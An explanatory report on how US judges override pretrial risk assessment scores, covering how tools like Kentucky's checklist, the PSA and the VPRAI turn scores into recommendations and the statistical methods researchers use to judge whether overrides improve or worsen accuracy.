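# When judges override pretrial risk assessments: effects on accuracy and racial disparity

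## How courts use risk scores to decide release before trial

Many courts in the United States use pretrial risk assessments to estimate, soon after an arrest, how likely a person is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. A pretrial officer (a court or county employee) fills in a short checklist, and the points add up to a risk score. In many places, a written policy links each score to a recommendation, such as release or detention. The judge then decides whether to release the person. A decision that differs from the recommendation is called an override.

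Overrides are common. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool recommended release without conditions in 88% of them, and judges granted it in 63%. Researchers disagree about whether such gaps come from bad judgment, good judgment, or judges protecting themselves.

### From arrest to the first bail decision

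US jails book more than 10 million people a year, according to a January 2026 study by Multnomah County, Oregon, of its own risk tool. A formal hearing usually follows within 24 to 36 hours, and what happens before it depends on where the person was arrested.

In Kentucky, judges mostly decide pretrial release by telephone. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the process from 2011 to 2013. An officer interviewed the defendant in jail, calculated a risk score, and called a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The judge set bail in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the line, and no prosecutor had reviewed the case, since police in Kentucky have full authority to bring charges. Albright listened to eight such calls from 2019. They included the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the charges, and an account of the incident that quoted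 the police report. This is little information for a decision, but it includes the police's version of events, which most checklists leave out.

In New York City, staff of the Criminal Justice Agency, a nonprofit, interview people in the courthouse holding cells before arraignment. The judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer all receive the tool's result, and both lawyers can then argue for bail or release. Older research cited by Goh and colleagues suggests that judges give considerable weight to the prosecutor's request. In Virginia, a magistrate sets the first bail, and the risk assessment often comes only the next day, according to the R Street Institute's *Virginia's Criminal Justice Crossroads*, so the tool matters mainly when a judge later reviews the bail decision.

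Judges have much the same options everywhere. A judge can release a defendant on recognizance, meaning on a promise to return to court, and can add conditions such as check-ins with an officer, drug tests or GPS monitoring. With an unsecured bond, the defendant pays nothing up front but promises to pay a set sum after a missed court date. With money bail, the defendant must pay or secure a sum before leaving jail. The most restrictive option is outright detention, which New York calls remand.

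When a judge sets money bail, the defendant's release depends on whether they can pay it. *Who decides* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay, and Kentucky bans commercial bail bond agents, who in most states will post the money for a fee. He spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

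States differ widely in what they allow judges to consider. A Kentucky judge must consider how likely the defendant is to flee or miss trial and whether release would endanger the public. A New York judge may consider only what bears on the defendant's return to court, and may not set bail because the defendant seems dangerous. The New York rule is somewhat less clear in practice, because the statute also has a long list of factors that judges must consider, which since 2022 has included any history of using or possessing firearms and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. The same reason for detaining a man with a history of violence can therefore be lawful in Kentucky but not in New York.

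### How a checklist becomes a score

Kentucky's checklist from this period is a useful example because it is short and its point values are public. From March 2011 to June 2013, it had twelve yes-or-no questions and a maximum score of 24 points. The state's pretrial agency built it by fitting a regression, a statistical model of how strongly each fact is associated with an outcome, to its own court records. The agency combined missed court dates and new arrests into a single outcome.

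Suppose police in Lexington arrest a woman named Ruth in 2012 for shoplifting, a misdemeanor. She moved to the area eight months ago and works full time. She has another misdemeanor case open. She also has one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and she missed one court date in that case.

| Question | Points at stake | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and in the area for twelve months? | 2 if no | 2 |
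| Verified means of support? | 1 if no | 0 |
| Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | 1 if yes | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending? | 7 if yes | 7 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanor case? | 2 if yes | 2 |
| Earlier missed date for a criminal traffic violation? | 1 if yes | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanor convictions? | 2 if yes | 2 |
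| Prior felony convictions? | 1 if yes | 0 |
| Prior violent crime convictions? | 1 if yes | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | 2 if yes | 0 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape? | 3 if yes | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony? | 1 if yes | 0 |
| **Total** | **24** | **13** |

Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, so Ruth is at the top of the moderate range. More than half of her points come from the open case. The shoplifting charge adds no points. A serious felony charge would have added only one point, but that would have made her high risk.

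The judge would not have known how close Ruth was to a cutoff, because officers reported only the risk level over the phone, not the points. If a court had dismissed her open case the week before, she would have scored 6 instead of 13, and the judge would still have heard "moderate". The point values are also less settled than they look in a table. Until March 2011, an earlier version of the checklist gave 5 points for an open case instead of 7, and 4 for a missed court date instead of 2.

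### How a score becomes a recommendation

Someone has to decide what action to recommend for each score, such as Ruth's 13, and in Kentucky the legislature did so. A law that took effect in June 2011 recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for people at high risk. Legislators wanted fewer people in jail, so they chose a cut-off that put about 90% of cases in the low or moderate range. Judges had been releasing people without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching judges' existing practice would have recommended release for scores below 4, not below 14.

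Both cut-offs are compatible with the same predictions. A Kentucky judge who set money bail for Ruth might have thought the checklist's rating of her was wrong, or might have accepted that she was a moderate risk but disagreed with the legislature about what to do with moderate-risk defendants. The court record looks the same in either case, so a study's count of overrides may include both kinds of disagreement.

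### Three other tools

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is the most widely used national tool, and Kentucky switched to it in July 2013. Its developers drew on about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. It uses nine factors and requires no interview. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, it separately estimates the risk of failure to appear, a new criminal arrest, and a new violent criminal arrest. The judge receives a score from 1 to 6 for each of the first two and a yes-or-no flag for the third. The PSA itself does not include recommendations. A jurisdiction may attach its own to the scores, as Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* explains, so the same scores can lead to different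 advice in different counties.

Virginia's tool is the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI). It produces a single level from 1 to 6 for the chance of any pretrial failure. Rose (2018), in *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) & Praxis Overview*, sets out the revised version, which has eight factors and a maximum of 14 points. Ruth would get 2 points for her open case and 2 for her criminal record, which puts her at level 2. Pretrial officers then look up the level in a grid called the Praxis, which also takes account of the type of charge:

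| Level (points) | Non-violent misdemeanor | Drunk driving | Non-violent felony | Violent misdemeanor | Violent felony or firearm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0–2) | Release | Release | Release | Release | Release, supervision II |
| 2 (3–4) | Release | Release, monitoring | Release, monitoring | Release, monitoring | Release, supervision III |
| 3 (5–6) | Release, monitoring | Release, monitoring | Release, supervision I | Release, supervision I | Detain |
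| 4 (7–8) | Release, supervision I | Release, supervision I | Release, supervision II | Release, supervision II | Detain |
| 5 (9–10) | Release, supervision II | Release, supervision II | Release, supervision III | Detain | Detain |
| 6 (11–14) | Detain | Detain | Detain | Detain | Detain |

Monitoring means a reminder before each court date and a check for new offences. Supervision adds meetings with an officer, which are monthly at level I, every other week at level II and weekly at level III. Ruth goes home without supervision. She was one point short of high risk in Kentucky but is near the bottom of Virginia's scale, mostly because Virginia gives an open case much less weight.

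"High risk" is also a relative term. In the 14,383 supervised cases behind the revised VPRAI, 1.9% of defendants at level 1 failed to appear and 2.2% had a new arrest. At level 6, where the Praxis recommends detention whatever the charge, the figures were 8.6% and 14.2%. Most of the people at the top level, in other words, came to court and stayed out of trouble. (They were also people whom judges had chosen to release under supervision. Nobody observes what the detained would have done, and this missing-outcome problem hangs over every attempt to grade an override.)

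New York City's Release Assessment predicts only court attendance, in keeping with New York law. It uses seven factors to produce a score from 0 to 25, with higher scores indicating a better chance of attendance. Among released people, 96% of those with a score of 25 attended every court date, compared with fewer than half of those with 11 or lower. The tool gives the judge one of three recommendations: release on recognizance, "consider all options", or not recommended for release on recognizance. People who score 19 or more are always recommended for release on recognizance. For scores from 12 to 18, the recommendation can depend on the charge, with a stricter standard for violent felonies. The designers assumed that judges would want extra assurance in those cases, even though people facing violent felony charges are, if anything, more likely than others to return to court.

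### What counts as an override

A harsh override is a decision to detain someone, or to set money bail, when the tool recommends release. A lenient override is a decision to release someone when the tool recommends detention. Which kinds are possible depends on local policy. Kentucky's 2011 law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so only harsh overrides were possible. In New York, a judge cannot override a recommendation to "consider all options", because any decision is consistent with it. A New York judge who orders supervised release when the tool recommends release on recognizance departs from the tool more mildly, since the defendant still goes home.

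The word "override" also suggests more deliberation than there may have been. Kentucky judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, but they only had to say a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk". For New York, Goh and colleagues cannot tell whether a judge who departed from the recommendation had rejected it or never looked at it.

Pretrial officers can also override a risk assessment, and their overrides are easily confused with those of judges. In Virginia, the officer consults the Praxis grid and then makes a recommendation to the court, which may differ from the grid's. Rose reports that officers with Praxis training followed the grid 80% of the time. When an officer has departed from the grid, a judge who follows the officer also departs from it, while a judge who overrules the officer may return to the grid's recommendation. An override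 rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose decisions it counts and which recommendation it uses as the baseline.

A failure to appear is a missed court date during release before trial, and a new arrest is an arrest for a new offence during that time. Economists often call either or both "pretrial misconduct". Exact definitions vary. In its *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025), the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services counts a new arrest on the PSA scale only if the offence could carry jail time. When the department reports outcomes for defendants under supervision, it counts only new arrests that led a court to revoke bail, a narrower measure that gives a lower number.

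### How widely courts use these tools

Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* also lists roughly 150 counties and cities elsewhere, including Los Angeles, Cook County (Chicago) and Harris County (Houston). A few of these are starting in 2026. In Virginia, pretrial agencies served 124 of the state's 133 cities and counties in fiscal year 2025 and completed 42,270 investigations.

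Judges in these places keep the final say. Kentucky's statute comes closest to binding them. Under it, the court "shall consider" the risk assessment and "shall order" a low-risk defendant released without money up front (FindLaw's text as of January 2025). But the court decides whether the defendant is low risk, and it weighs other factors alongside the assessment. Virginia's recommendations are non-binding and remain so under the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend and reenact § 19.2-152.4:3* (2026), which requires officers to assess defendants and present recommendations "to assist courts". The nearest thing to an exception is a Kentucky programme, studied in a separate paper by Albright (2025), that released low-level arrestees automatically and without bail.

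Virginia is replacing the VPRAI and the Praxis with the PSA and a matrix that suggests conditions once a judge has decided to release a defendant. The state expects to finish by the end of 2028. Neither new tool recommends release or detention, so after the change, a Virginia judge who detains a defendant with low scores will no longer be overriding the tool in the sense that matters for most of the research.

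### Three views of why judges override

Judges vary enormously in how closely they follow the recommendations, as the American Constitution Society (2018) found in both Kentucky and Virginia. One view is that overrides are mostly errors. The best-known figure supporting it comes from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), who found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Others see overrides as useful corrections by judges with private information, meaning facts the tool does not use, such as the details of the charge or signs of mental illness. A third view is that overrides are mainly about caution and blame. The press may report it when a judge releases a man who then hurts someone, but nobody can show that a man kept in jail would have behaved well.

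The disagreement is largely factual. It concerns whether missed court dates and new arrests go up or down when judges follow the recommendations more often, whether some judges are reliably better than the tool and could be identified in advance by a court, and whether overrides fall more heavily on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same scores. A prior question is how anyone could know that a particular override was wrong.

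## How to tell whether an override was right

Nobody can tell whether a single override was right. When a judge detains a defendant whom the tool would have released, nobody learns what he would have done if released. If the judge instead releases a defendant against the tool's advice, the court learns what he does, but one result is weak evidence. More than nine in ten supervised defendants at the top of Virginia's risk scale came to court, so when a judge releases one of them and he returns, the judge may have assessed him correctly or may simply have seen the more likely outcome.

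Researchers therefore evaluate overrides as a group, asking whether a judge's decisions lead to more missed court dates and new arrests than following the tool would have.

### The outcomes nobody observes

In an invented example, a tool recommends release for 1,000 people, and a judge releases 900 and detains the other 100. Of the 900 released, 108 (12%) fail, meaning they miss a court date or are arrested again before trial.

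Judging the 100 overrides requires knowing what the failure rate would have been if the judge had followed the tool and released all 1,000 defendants. If none of the 100 would have failed, the total number of failures stays at 108 and the rate is 10.8%. If all of them would have failed, the total is 208 and the rate is 20.8%. The court's records are compatible with any rate in that range.

The 12% applies to everyone only if the judge chose the 100 in a way that had nothing to do with their real risk. If she detained them because of threats described in the police report, they may well be more dangerous than their scores suggest, and 12% is too low. If she reacted to things that don't matter, 12% may be about right. Applying the 12% to everyone therefore assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether her reasons were good. Angelova and colleagues call the resulting error selection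 bias and define it as the true failure rate of everyone below a given score, minus the rate among those whom judges released. If 32 of the 100 would have failed, the true rate is 140 in 1,000, or 14%, and the bias is 2 percentage points.

Researchers can check judges' lenient overrides against what happened, but not their harsh ones. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates it with loans. If a loan officer approves someone a model would have refused, the lender later sees whether the borrower repays, but if the officer refuses someone the model would have approved, there is no loan and so no repayment to observe.

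Some places are therefore easier to study than others. Kentucky's 2011 law allowed only harsh overrides. In Dane County, Wisconsin, most overrides were lenient, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). In the 948 cases where the judge saw the tool's recommendation, judges went against it by releasing the defendant without cash bail in 17.1% and by requiring cash bail in 7.4%.

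### Ranking people differently, or drawing the line elsewhere

Suppose ten defendants are ranked by risk score, and local policy recommends releasing the nine with the lowest scores. A judge who releases only the lowest seven has made two overrides because she wants a lower release rate, even though she agrees with all of the tool's predictions. A judge who releases nine people, but replaces one of the recommended nine with the defendant who has the highest score, disagrees with the tool about who is risky.

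When a judge and a tool disagree about who is risky, outcome data can test which of them ranks people better. If the judge does, the people she releases will miss court or be rearrested less often than an equal number chosen by the tool. The choice of release rate depends instead on how many people one is willing to jail to prevent one missed court date or one new arrest. Outcome data can inform that choice, but they can't show that releasing 70% of defendants is a prediction error.

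### The same-release-rate comparison

Angelova and colleagues separate the two with a simple device. They ignore the official cut-off and move the tool's cut-off up or down until the tool would release the same share of people as the judge. Then they subtract:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the misconduct rate (missed court dates or new arrests) among the people judge $j$ releases, $s(j)$ is the score cut-off that gives the tool the same release rate as that judge, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the misconduct rate the tool would have at that cut-off. The result is positive if the judge did worse than the tool and negative if the judge did better.

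The table applies this to two invented judges, Adams and Baker, who each see 1,000 similar defendants.

| | Released | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool at the official cut-off | 900 | 126 | 14% |
| Judge Adams | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| Tool at Adams's release rate | 800 | 104 | 13% |
| Judge Baker | 700 | 84 | 12% |
| Tool at Baker's release rate | 700 | 84 | 12% |

Baker predicted no better than the tool. His failure rate was 12%, against 14% for the tool at its official cut-off, but only because he jailed more people. At his release rate, the tool would also have had a 12% failure rate, so his difference is zero. Adams's difference is plus 2 percentage points, because her choices led to 16 more failures than the tool's would have with the same number of people in jail. Since each comparison holds the number in jail constant, it doesn't require a judgment about how much harm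 detention does.

The missing outcomes matter where Adams and the tool disagree. Suppose that 740 people are on both lists of 800, and that 96 of them fail. Adams also releases 60 people whom the tool would have detained, and 24 of them fail, for a total of 120 failures. The tool would instead have released 60 people whom Adams detained. The table assumes that 8 of them would have failed, for a total of 104. In a real court, nobody knows how many of those 60 would have failed, and researchers have several ways of estimating the number or doing without it.

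The comparison also assumes that judges are trying to prevent the outcome it counts. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, note that a judge may care about racial inequities, or about violent crime more than other crime. A judge who tolerates extra missed court dates to prevent a few assaults will look unskilled on a measure that counts both the same. To address this, Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis with missed dates alone, new arrests alone, violent arrests alone, and a measure that weights each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. The results were similar each time, so differing priorities among these outcomes probably don't explain their findings, though a judge could still have aims that none of these measures captures.

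### Best-case and worst-case bounds

The most cautious approach is to assume nothing about the detained and report the whole range. Anywhere from none to all of the 60 people whom Adams detained and the tool would have released might have failed. The tool would then have between 96 and 156 failures, a rate of 12% to 19.5%. Adams could be anywhere from 3 points worse than the tool to 4.5 points better.

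The range is certain to contain the true value if the court's records are accurate, but here it is too wide to show who did better. D'Amour shows that the range widens the more often the judge detains people whom the tool would release, so bounds are useful where that is rare. It was not rare enough in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where simple bounds put the share of judges who did worse than the tool anywhere from 0% to 98%.

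Presumably, some detained people would have failed if released and others would not. The other methods get a narrower range of answers by assuming something about the people detained or about how cases reach judges.

### Contraction

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which starts from the most lenient judge in a court and uses only observed outcomes. It requires judges who differ in how many people they release and a court that assigns cases more or less at random, so that every judge sees a similar mix of people.

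Suppose Judge Clark, the most lenient in Adams's court, releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 130 fail. A researcher removes the 100 with the highest risk scores from those 900, as if they had been detained based on their scores. If 30 of those 100 failed, then 100 of the remaining 800 failed, a rate of 12.5%. Adams also released 800 of 1,000, but 15% of hers failed, so combining Clark's releases with the tool's ranking gave a lower failure rate at the same release rate.

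But the remaining 800 people were selected by both Clark and the tool, because Clark had already detained 100 people before the tool's ranking was applied. If she was good at spotting dangerous defendants whom the tool would have missed, the tool gets credit for her judgment. The method also can't evaluate release rates above Clark's 90%, and it relies heavily on one judge's caseload, which may be small. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic, which seems fair. It is most convincing when the most lenient judge releases nearly everyone, because her own detention decisions then have little effect on the result.

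### Imputation from recorded facts

Imputation fills in each detained defendant's missing outcome using the outcomes of released defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

In *Smart decarceration*, DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque estimated how many detained people would have had a new arrest if released. They studied 28,188 people who entered a large county jail system in the Southeast in 2017 and 2018. The county held 8,199 of them for their whole pretrial period. The researchers used a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees. Each tree sorts the released people into small groups by facts such as age and prior convictions. Each detained person is then matched to a group in every tree, and the trees' combined results give a forecast for that person. Using eighteen recorded facts per person, the researchers forecast new arrests for 24% of the detained, compared with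 an actual figure of 22% among the released.

The forecast's accuracy depends on the file containing whatever led the judge to detain. DeMichele and colleagues give the example of a court that detains people with certain tattoos, or people whose families don't come to the hearing. If such people are riskier, a forecast based on age and criminal record will underestimate their risk. The researchers also tried four other statistical methods, which supported the first result. But all five methods used recorded facts, so their agreement can't show that the record includes everything important.

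Imputation also needs released people who resemble the detained. If every judge in a county detains everyone charged with murder, there are no released murder defendants to learn from, however complete the files are. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail for this kind of data even when judges have no private information. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes one proposed remedy, which is to fill in a bad outcome wherever decision-makers consistently reject a type of case. For bail, that would mean assuming that judges are right whenever they consistently detain a type of defendant. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by assuming that the recorded facts account for the judges' choices and that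 every type of defendant has some chance of release. It gives a range instead where judges may have used unrecorded facts.

The choice of method can matter a great deal. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, trained models to predict missed court dates from 90,732 Pennsylvania cases, and handled the detained in five ways:

- counting them as people who would have appeared;
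- counting them as people who would have failed to appear;
- leaving them out;
- leaving them out, but giving extra weight to released people who had looked likely to be detained;
- copying the outcomes of the most similar released people.

The choice among these ways of handling detained defendants changed the predictions more than the choice among three types of model did. The extra weighting made almost no difference compared with leaving detained defendants out. Steging and Zbiegień were building predictive models, but a researcher who evaluates judges must also estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, and has no better way to check which estimate is right.

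### Extrapolation across judges

The most influential recent work relies on how courts assign cases to judges. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, explain the idea with an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. Few of her defendants' outcomes are missing, so the failure rate among those she releases is very close to the true rate for all her defendants. If a rota gives every judge the same mix of people, the true rate is the same for the other judges' defendants.

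Few courts have a judge who releases every defendant, but many have some who come close. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants and 13% of those fail, while another releases 90% and 13.5% fail. The failure rate rises by half a point for every ten-point increase in the release rate. Extending that trend to a 100% release rate gives an estimated failure rate of 14%. With dozens of judges, a researcher fits one line through all of their rates.

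Angelova and colleagues fitted such lines for 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, whose release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. At 100% release, the line for all defendants reached a misconduct rate of 14.7%. They then fitted a line using only people with scores low enough for the tool to recommend release, just over 80% of the total, and it reached 13.8%. So if judges had followed the tool exactly, about 13.8% of the people released would have missed court or had a new arrest. Repeating this at other score cut-offs gave the tool's misconduct rate at a series of release rates. The researchers joined these points with straight lines, since a points checklist can't produce every release rate, and compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate.

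The assignment of cases must be as good as random, and the line must stay straight beyond the range of the judges used to draw it. The first condition can be partly checked. Among defendants who came in on similar shifts, Angelova and colleagues found no sign that some judges were getting different kinds of people, at least on recorded characteristics. The second condition is harder to check. In the invented example, a true rate of 14% implies that about 18.5% of the 100 people in every 1,000 whom even the lenient judge detained would fail. If those are the people any judge would recognise as dangerous, and half of them would fail, the true rate is about 17%.

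The estimate is most reliable where the line has to be extended least. Angelova and colleagues report that at the lower scores, at least one judge usually released everyone. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, and used bounds for the remaining people, they estimated that at least 87% of judges did worse than the tool, compared with 90% originally. Using a curve instead of a straight line changed the estimate for all defendants from 14.7% to 13.5%, so the exact levels are less certain than the broad pattern.

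Extrapolation has an advantage over many older studies that use judge assignment. Those studies usually assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would, plus some others. This implies that all judges rank defendants equally well, which is a poor assumption for a study testing whether they do. Extrapolation requires only that the average relationship between release rates and misconduct rates be stable enough to extend.

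Results for a particular judge are still imprecise. The study included judges with as few as 100 cases. If such a judge releases 83 people and 15% of them fail, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, far larger than the differences at issue. Angelova and colleagues therefore mainly report the share of judges who do better or worse than the tool, after adjusting for chance.

### Randomizing what the judge sees

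Researchers can also run an experiment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes one that ran in Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they came in, and court staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores, a recommendation and the supporting criminal history only when the case number was even. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The lawyers sometimes also told the judge about the defendant's job, family or criminal history.

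Ben-Michael and colleagues show that such a trial can measure a change in judges' errors even though it can't measure how many errors they make. In another invented example, a judge sees 1,000 cases without the tool and releases 750 people, of whom 150 fail and 600 behave well. In 1,000 cases with the tool, the judge releases 760, of whom 148 fail and 612 behave well. Nobody knows how many of each 1,000 would behave well if released, but because chance sorted the cases, the number should be about the same in both groups and cancel out when they are compared. The judge released 12 more of these people with the tool, and so wrongly detained about 12 fewer. Adding the two failures avoided, the tool reduced errors by about 14 per 1,000 cases.

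The method assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If the judge told a defendant that the tool had rated him a high risk, and this changed his behavior, the comparison would be inaccurate. The same judge also handled both groups of cases, so if reading the scores changed how the judge thought about the odd-numbered cases too, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

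The experiment's bigger limitation is that it tests whether judges do better with the tool than without it, rather than whether their overrides were right. A tool that judges ignore will show no benefit even if its predictions are excellent and every override is a mistake. To compare judges with the tool acting alone, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to use bounds again, because no defendant in Dane County was released on the tool's decision alone. Their bounds are tighter than the simple kind because they combine data from both halves of the trial and because the judge fairly rarely required cash bail against the tool's advice.

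### What arrests and missed dates leave out

Even if no outcomes were missing, the records would be an imperfect guide to who deserved release, because police arrest some people who have done nothing and many offences never lead to an arrest. Suppose a judge releases a young man with a high score because she thinks the police in his neighbourhood make a lot of weak arrests. If they arrest him again on thin evidence, her decision counts as a failure in the data, although the new arrest may be a sign that she was right.

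People also miss court dates without fleeing. They forget, or can't get a ride or a day off work, and may turn up the following week. A judge who detains only those likely to leave the state may therefore seem bad at predicting missed dates in general.

The conditions of release can also change behaviour. If a judge overrides a recommendation to detain, orders weekly check-ins, and the defendant comes to court, he may never have been a serious risk, or the check-ins may have worked. Money bail raises the same problem, since one argument for it is that people behave better when they have money at stake. Angelova and colleagues cite research finding that money bail does not change the risk of misconduct among people who get out, so they treat it as a way of deciding who is released.

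Studies also differ in how they classify money bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat any cash bail as the harsh decision, whether or not the person pays. Many evidently do get out, since 58 of the 238 people who received cash bail without the printout in the trial's first year missed a court date. Steging and Zbiegień count people who had not paid in full as detained. Angelova and colleagues count anyone who gets out before trial as released, so in their data a judge who sets money bail for a low-risk defendant has overridden the tool's recommendation only if the bail isn't paid.

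## The view that overrides make release decisions less accurate

People who regard most overrides as errors argue that even a short checklist ranks defendants by risk better than most judges do, so a judge who departs from the ranking usually makes it worse. They need not believe that risk tools are very accurate. On this view, if judges overrode the tools less often, fewer released people would miss court or be arrested again, even if courts released the same number of people.

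For example, the hypothetical Judge Adams released as many people as the tool would have, but she detained 60 people it would have released and released 60 others in their place, which resulted in 16 more failures.

A judge sees everything the tool uses and more, but the extra information helps only if she gives it the right weight. Angelova and colleagues cite earlier research on two things that may sway a judge but have little to do with risk: the defendant's appearance and whether the local football team won that week. The tool gives the same facts the same score every time. People who hold this view call the judge's inconsistency "noise", and they think it usually reduces her accuracy more than reading the police report improves it.

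### Judges and a machine-learning model in New York City

The modern version of the argument draws mostly on Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of New York City. They trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and compared its ranking of defendants with the judges' decisions. DeMichele and colleagues report that judges released about half of the 1% of defendants the model ranked riskiest, a group with a 63% rate of new arrests, but they don't say which of the study's defendants these figures cover. They also report an estimate that releasing people by the model's ranking could cut crime by nearly 20% without changing the release rate.

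The judges in that study had never seen the model, so they weren't overriding it. The results suggest that judges working alone are worse than a good model at ranking people by risk, but they can't show what judges do after reading a score. A judge who sees a score might follow it in most cases and depart from it only when she knows something important, in which case her overrides could be much better than her unaided decisions.

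It was also unclear whether the judges had made mistakes or cared about something other than the outcome the model predicted. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, points out that Kleinberg and colleagues pooled all the judges' decisions. They therefore had to assume that every judge had the same aims, that those aims didn't depend on who the defendant was, and that private information didn't differ between judges. Rambachan designed a test that drops all three assumptions.

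### Mistakes that a judge's preferences can't explain

Suppose a judge detains everyone she thinks has more than a 30% chance of missing court. If her predictions are accurate on average, then in any group, the people she releases must miss court less than 30% of the time, and the people she detains would have missed it more than 30% of the time. This is true whatever she learned in the courtroom and whatever cut-off she uses.

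Now suppose that the people she releases from a group with long records miss court 40% of the time, while those she detains from a group with short records would have missed it at most 25% of the time. No single risk cut-off could produce both results, and she could have released the same number of people with fewer missed court dates. The researcher can calculate the 25% upper limit because cases are assigned to judges by rota. The most lenient fifth of judges release many people whom this judge would detain, which shows how often those people miss court, and the researcher assumes that everyone the lenient judges detained would have missed it.

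Rambachan applied the test to the 25 busiest judges in New York City, who decided 243,118 cases between November 2008 and November 2013. The main version of the test compares only defendants of the same race and age group, so a judge who prefers to be lenient with young people, or who discriminates by race, can pass as long as she ranks people sensibly within each group. At least five of the 25 judges (20%) failed. Under other assumptions about the judges' preferences, as many as eight failed. These counts include a correction because some judges will fail by chance when 25 are tested. Without the correction, 12 failed.

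The test resolves nearly every doubt in the judge's favor, and a judge can predict quite badly and still pass. The 20% who failed (five of 25 judges) is therefore a minimum, so the result may support the view that overrides are mostly errors more strongly than it appears to.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, find that judges erred mainly by treating very safe and very risky defendants too much alike. The worst misrankings all involved people in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and for most of the judges who failed the test, they involved Black defendants. Every judge passed when the test included only people in the middle of the risk range.

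The share of judges who failed the test rose to at least 64% when it counted new arrests as well as missed court dates. This is weaker evidence of error than it appears, because New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. When Rambachan and Ludwig allowed for judges giving different weights to missed dates, non-violent arrests and violent arrests, the share was again at least 20%.

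The test still assumes that the judges' aims depend only on the recorded characteristics it allows for. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of marriage, which the data don't record. If judges are reluctant to jail married people, and married people miss court more often, a judge could fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk.

Rambachan also estimated the effect of replacing the judges who failed with a statistical rule. He judged the results by a weighted combination of missed court dates and detention, under worst-case assumptions about the missing outcomes. Automating only the decisions about people with very high or very low risk did at least as well as the judges, and up to 20% better. Automating all of their decisions was sometimes better and sometimes worse, by as much as 25%, depending on how much weight detention received. The New York results therefore support limiting judges'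 discretion at the extremes of risk more strongly than limiting it in all cases.

### Overrides of a real tool in a mid-Atlantic city

The 62 judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied had a risk assessment tool when they decided 37,855 bail cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had used risk scores since the mid-2000s and had built the tool from its own records. Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report also included a recommendation, the defendant's criminal history, a description of the charges, and facts that the tool did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless. The tool recommended detention for anyone with a new-arrest score of 6, which was about 16% of defendants. It recommended release for everyone else, in most cases with regular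 check-ins by phone or in person.

The judges evidently read the recommendations, because the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. But they overrode the tool in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the people it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

| | Released | Detained |
|---|---|---|
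| Tool recommended release | 28,208 (14% failed) | 3,784 (harsh overrides) |
| Tool recommended detention | 3,142 (lenient overrides, 29% failed) | 2,721 |

"Failed" in the table means that the person missed a court date or was arrested again. People released through lenient overrides failed 29% of the time, twice as often as those whom judges released on the tool's advice. That rate alone doesn't prove that the lenient overrides were wrong, but to make up for the additional failures, the judges' harsh overrides would have had to pick out people who were much riskier than the tool suggested.

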